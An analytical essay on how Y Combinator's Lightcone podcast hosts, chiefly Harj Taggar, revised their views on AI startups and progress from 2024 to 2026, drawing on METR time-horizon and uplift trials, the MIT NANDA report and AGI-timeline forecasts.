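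The models did worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and that its staff didn't find any of the results useful. But the models were improving at this kind of task too. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

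The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model's horizon could therefore rise quickly from 3 minutes to 30 without the model getting much better, as in the ten-step illustration.

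Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the horizons often don't apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Taggar's approach has an advantage here, because a startup's customers bring the missing context, awkward cases and unclear instructions.

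### METR's developer trials

METR has also measured whether AI makes people faster. In its first trial, in early 2025, it randomly decided which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for, and they took 19% longer on those tasks. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports this result. The programmers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still thought it had. That is a good reason to be careful with founders' impressions of how much a new model has helped, although it matters less for Diode, because whether its board worked could be tested directly.

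The result is now out of date because the models have improved so much. METR has also found the trial hard to repeat. Programmers have become less willing to take part if they might have to work without AI, according to Rosa Del Mar (2026). If the people who refuse are the ones who benefit most, a new trial would make AI look less useful than it is.

In November 2026 METR tried a design that avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot tests something close to Taggar's question about what people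 can do with a new model that they couldn't do with the last one, but with random assignment and a fixed task. It was small and covered one kind of work, and AI tends to do best on work like this, where results are easy to check.

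## How did expectations on Lightcone change between 2024 and 2025?

In late 2024 the hosts expected AI to take over the work of whole teams, and in January 2025 they expected very small companies to grow faster than almost any startup before them. By December 2025 they thought models were improving gradually, and they had noticed that successful startups were still hiring. Taggar's own remarks are mostly about products, customers and staff. His view of what startups could build and sell changed, but he gives no date for AGI in the remarks credited to him.

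### Late 2024: AI that replaces whole teams

On *Are We In An AI Hype Cycle?*, released on 22 August 2024, the hosts discussed whether AI was a bubble like cryptocurrency. Students at Harvard and MIT had told them that this concern made them wary of AI startups. According to OneCerebral's newsletter summary, *Are we in an AI hype cycle?*, one host replied that even if model development "froze today", there would still be five years' worth of innovation in building products on top of the models. Nobody can test that claim because the models kept improving, but it's an argument for starting a company whether or not AGI is close.

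Three months later the hosts were bolder. Lightcone's *Exploring the Future of Vertical AI Agents* is a transcript of the episode YC released as *Vertical AI Agents Could Be 10X Bigger Than SaaS*. SaaS (software as a service) is software that customers rent and use through a browser. Friedman said it had produced more than 300 companies worth at least a billion dollars, and that each could have an AI equivalent that sells both the software and the work now done by the people who use it. Hu thought these companies could be even bigger because businesses spend far more on wages than on software.

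Taggar almost certainly made the remark that AI gets better "every three months", since a colleague had just asked him by name how AI products had changed. He recalled that products from the winter 2023 batch "spat out some text", such as blog posts for small businesses. Now the hosts were talking about agents that would replace entire teams and business functions. He compared the change to slowly boiling a frog, and said he had never seen such a rate of progress. His evidence was two years of improving products. The replacement of whole teams was still a prediction, and he didn't say when it would happen.

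Taggar had learned at Triplebyte why replacing a whole team might be easier to sell than replacing half of one. Triplebyte's software did part of a recruiter's job, so recruiters saw it as a threat, yet the company needed their approval to sell it. He thought AI could now do the entire first round of screening, and a young company that used it might never hire a recruiting team. One of the hosts, probably Taggar, made the same argument about Momentic, which sells automated software testing to heads of engineering and doesn't need the testers to agree. This explains how such a product could be sold despite objections from the people it threatens, but it doesn't show that the product does their job as well as they do.

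He also said that after Triplebyte raised a large funding round, he was supposed to hire a marketing executive and build a department. Instead he hired an MIT engineer who had learned online advertising to sell a smart frying pan. At one point the engineer was spending about a million dollars a month on campaigns, and people who saw them assumed Triplebyte had hundreds of employees, when it had about 50. Taggar thought language models would give engineers far more of this kind of leverage. But the engineer did this without language models, so the story is mainly evidence for hiring good engineers.

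One of the hosts compared doubts about AI with early doubts about web software. Salesforce co-founder Marc Benioff had told YC that few people at first believed serious business software could run over the internet. Early web applications were slow and clumsy because they reloaded the whole page at every click. Friedman dated the improvement to 2004, when browsers added a way to fetch new data in the background. The hosts expected complaints that AI makes things up to become just as outdated.

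The comparison is a good reminder that a product's current faults may not last. But it uses a case in which the doubters were wrong and one new browser feature had solved much of the problem. Nobody knew of a similar fix for models that invent facts. Friedman also said that about 30 companies tried to put Microsoft Office online and all lost to Google, which is less encouraging for founders.

### January 2025: faster growth with fewer people

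In the New Year episode each host made a prediction for 2025, but none predicted AGI. Taggar predicted that by the end of the year most people would have bought something with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the same value as a currency such as the dollar. *Forecasts for 2025*, by the blogger apsv, lists the other hosts' predictions. Hu expected AI research to win another Nobel Prize, Friedman expected a convincing video call with an AI, and Tan made a jokey prediction about Dogecoin and Elon Musk's government-efficiency project.

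Later that month the hosts recorded an episode at a YC retreat for about 300 founders, with Buchheit as their guest. In the transcript, Lightcone's *AI Revolution*, Speaker 2 appears to be Taggar, though the speaker labels are sometimes wrong. He said YC used to tell companies to aim for a million dollars of annual recurring revenue within 12 to 18 months of the batch. Some now reached that in six months, he said, and the old target felt more like a minimum. One founder who had just reached a million wanted to reach 20 million within the year. Taggar noted that this was only a goal, but said people would have dismissed it as nonsense a couple of years earlier.

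He thought customers explained much of the change. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, had said at the retreat that somebody at a big company had always said no to new kinds of software, but nobody was saying no to AI. If Levie was right, the comparison with early web software was already out of date, because AI startups no longer had to persuade doubters.

Taggar said customers wanted software that could do a person's job, and that making it work as well as the person was "very, very hard". Ten or fifteen companies might compete for the same contract, but a technical founder who wasn't very good at selling could still win it by having the only product that worked.

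Buchheit had asked Altman at the retreat whether any of the founders' startups would exist in ten years. On the show, he said that nobody knew how quickly AGI would displace their work. He was inconsistent about whether AGI had arrived. He talked about what would happen "if" it was achieved, but also said "it actually happened" when recalling how unlikely it once seemed that a small nonprofit would develop AGI.

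People at the retreat had debated whether AI would make everyone obsolete, but Taggar was more interested in what would happen to founders' tools, which he said was hard enough to predict. His example was retrieval, which finds the relevant passages in a large collection of documents and gives them to a model. Startups might not need it if models could soon read the whole collection at once. Founders wanted to know whether what they were building would make sense in three to six months. This is the closest he came in the episode to discussing timelines, and he was looking only months ahead, a much shorter period than a debate about AGI would cover.

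### Spring 2025: coding and old startup ideas

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had coined "vibe coding" for letting a model write software while the programmer barely looks at the code. YC surveyed its winter 2025 batch about the practice, and the hosts discussed the answers in the March Lightcone episode *Vibe Coding Is The Future*. Friedman reported that a quarter of the founders estimated that AI had generated more than 95% of their code. That figure measures how much code AI generated, not how much work it saved, because the founders still had to decide what to build and do most of the debugging.

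The survey made Taggar wonder whether his definition of a great engineer, which had always included writing code quickly, was outdated. A few minutes later, asked how he would design Triplebyte's test today, he said he might test speed after all, but let candidates use AI and set the bar much higher. He admitted he was contradicting himself. He had interviewed thousands of engineers, and he knew that a candidate could paste many of his old questions into ChatGPT and get a perfect answer. But when Friedman asked whether a new test should ban AI, Taggar said he wasn't sure.

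In May, on Lightcone's *Startups Ideas You Can Now Build With AI* (2025), Taggar discussed startups that had failed before AI could do the work. Triplebyte recorded the results of technical interviews for years, and only in its third or fourth year could it train a useful model on them. Mercor, a newer hiring marketplace, could use language models to evaluate engineers from the start and then expand to other professions. He gave Mercor's founders credit for trying at all, because investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into recruiting marketplaces and had mostly been disappointed.

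Triplebyte was also a "full-stack" startup, meaning it ran a recruiting agency instead of selling software to one. It reached annualized revenue of about $24 million within a few years, but it had to manage a growing staff of interviewers and recruiters, which took money and attention. The hosts thought AI agents could now do that work. In December, Taggar told TBPN that several companies in the latest batch were trying this, including an insurance brokerage and a trusts and estates firm, according to TBPN Digest's *Harj Taggar on AI-native full-stack companies, selling to Fortune 500s* (2025). He said that a year earlier, most startups of this kind would have sold agents or tools for building them.

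On the May episode he also said a personal tutor in everyone's pocket was possible for the first time. Parents won't pay much for an online course their child abandons, but they already pay for good human tutors, so an app that matched one could charge far more. He gave no evidence that any app was that good yet.

Taggar had also seen YC get the timing wrong. When he returned in 2020, YC had little interest in startups that made tools for running machine-learning models, because those companies "never go anywhere". Friedman explained that the models didn't work well enough for anyone to need the tools. Founders who kept going for a few more years did very well. Taggar concluded that founders should follow their curiosity, which is sensible advice if you think nobody can predict when a technology will start working.

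### The MIT study

In October 2025 the hosts discussed a report from MIT's NANDA project that had gone viral for its finding that 95% of companies' AI projects fail. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 executives and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. About 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use with a measurable benefit.

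The popular version of the finding is misleading, because many of the 95% had never run a pilot. Among the organizations that ran one, about one in four succeeded. The study also used a small, non-random sample, relied heavily on what people told the researchers, and looked for a benefit within about six months, which isn't long for a large company.

According to Y Combinator's description of the episode, the real story was that big companies can't build AI products, which leaves room for startups that can. The study offers some support for this. Tools that companies developed with outside partners reached regular use about twice as often as tools they built alone. But the comparison didn't adjust for the possibility that companies buy tools for easy jobs and build their own for difficult ones. The study also attributes failures to the tools themselves, many of which didn't learn from corrections.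 YC has a stake in its reading because it funds startups that would benefit if it is right. Tan had also mentioned a counterexample on the show in January, the payments company Klarna, which claimed to be replacing software it rented with software it wrote using AI.

Taggar gave TBPN a more specific explanation, saying that engineers at large companies often don't believe in AI, so their employers can't build it and startups sign large customers unusually early. In January he had relayed Levie's remark that nobody was saying no. Both can be true if executives are keen to buy AI and their engineers are reluctant to build it. A startup that depends on that reluctance has a problem once the engineers change their minds.

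### December 2025: a calmer view

In Lightcone's *What Surprised Us Most In 2025* (2025), one host was most surprised by how stable the AI economy had become. A colleague attributed this to the models, which had "incrementally improved" without any step big enough to shake everything up. A year earlier, a founder without a good idea could wait a few months for a new model to make one possible. Now finding ideas was about as hard as it used to be. The transcript doesn't identify either speaker, so it's unclear whether Taggar had given up his view that things were changing every three months.

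In the only remark in the episode that is clearly his, Taggar said he had switched to Google's Gemini as his main model because it was more accurate than the other tools when he asked about something that had happened that day. A colleague asked whether he had tried Gemini inside the search product Perplexity. He hadn't, so he couldn't say how much of the difference came from the model and how much from Google's search index.

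The hosts were more clearly wrong about staffing. In November 2024 one of them called a billion-dollar company with ten employees "completely plausible", and in January 2025 Taggar said that fast-growing startups were managing with fewer people and expected to keep doing so. By December the hosts had seen companies that reached a million dollars of revenue with almost no employees raise money and hire teams much as companies always had. One host explained that AI had made it cheaper to produce things, so customers expected more, and competitors were hiring to give it to them. There were exceptions, such as Gamma, which makes presentation software and reached $100 million in annual revenue with about 50 people.

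One of the hosts also dismissed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. The host had never believed in such a "fast takeoff", both because scaling has diminishing returns and because people in organizations don't like change, which would give society time to adapt.

Both arguments are weaker than they sound. If computing power grows tenfold every few years, scaling still gives steady progress until that growth slows. A fast takeoff would also depend on AI finding better methods, which could get more out of the same chips. Reluctant office workers might slow the spread of AI through the economy, but they wouldn't stop an AI lab from automating its own research.

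The host also said that the scenario's writers had quietly moved their date and kept the title. But Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that when they published the scenario, they already expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than in the story. They later pushed their forecast back by one to two years because their first model hadn't allowed for improvements in AI getting harder to find.

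### The wider swing in timelines

Many other people in AI also became more excited early in 2025 and calmer later, but they were revising their predictions of when AGI would arrive. After o1 and o3, Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought it was three to five years away. But Wiblin reports that over the year, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

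Researchers had hoped that training a model to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also make it much better at messier jobs such as organizing an event, but that mostly didn't happen. More than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seems to have come from giving them longer to think, which gets expensive. A lab can go from no thinking time to a minute, but there aren't enough chips to give every question 100 minutes. Training by trial and reward was also very inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and get feedback only on whether its final answer was right.

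Wiblin wasn't sure these arguments justified the longer timelines, since labs had repeatedly run into diminishing returns on one method and found another. He also thought 2028 to 2032 could be decisive. Until then, AI companies can keep growing quickly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other industries, but after that there may be little left to take.

The hosts had less to revise, since a founder who loses a customer because an agent is unreliable has the same problem whether AGI is due in 2031 or 2033. The important change for them was that new models no longer upset everyone's plans every few months. This made their advice more conventional, though they remained very optimistic about startups.

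### What happened in 2026

By late January, Wiblin wrote, many people thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its coding agent, Claude Code, were starting to fix AI's trouble with working on its own. On 6 February, just six weeks after one of its hosts had said that there had been no major steps forward, Lightcone released *We're All Addicted To Claude Code*. In this interview, Calvin French-Owen, who had worked on OpenAI's coding agent, discussed why these tools suddenly felt so powerful.

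Most of the views about AGI that year came from guests. In March, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued that today's systems may be reaching their limits and that general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach. In April, Taggar and his three co-hosts interviewed Quan Vuong of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. According to Y Combinator's description of the episode, the company's robots could do some tasks without specific training, when a year earlier those tasks had needed hundreds of hours of data. Taggar likes this sort of before-and-after comparison, but the claim came from the company, which also described its progress as robotics' "GPT-1 moment".
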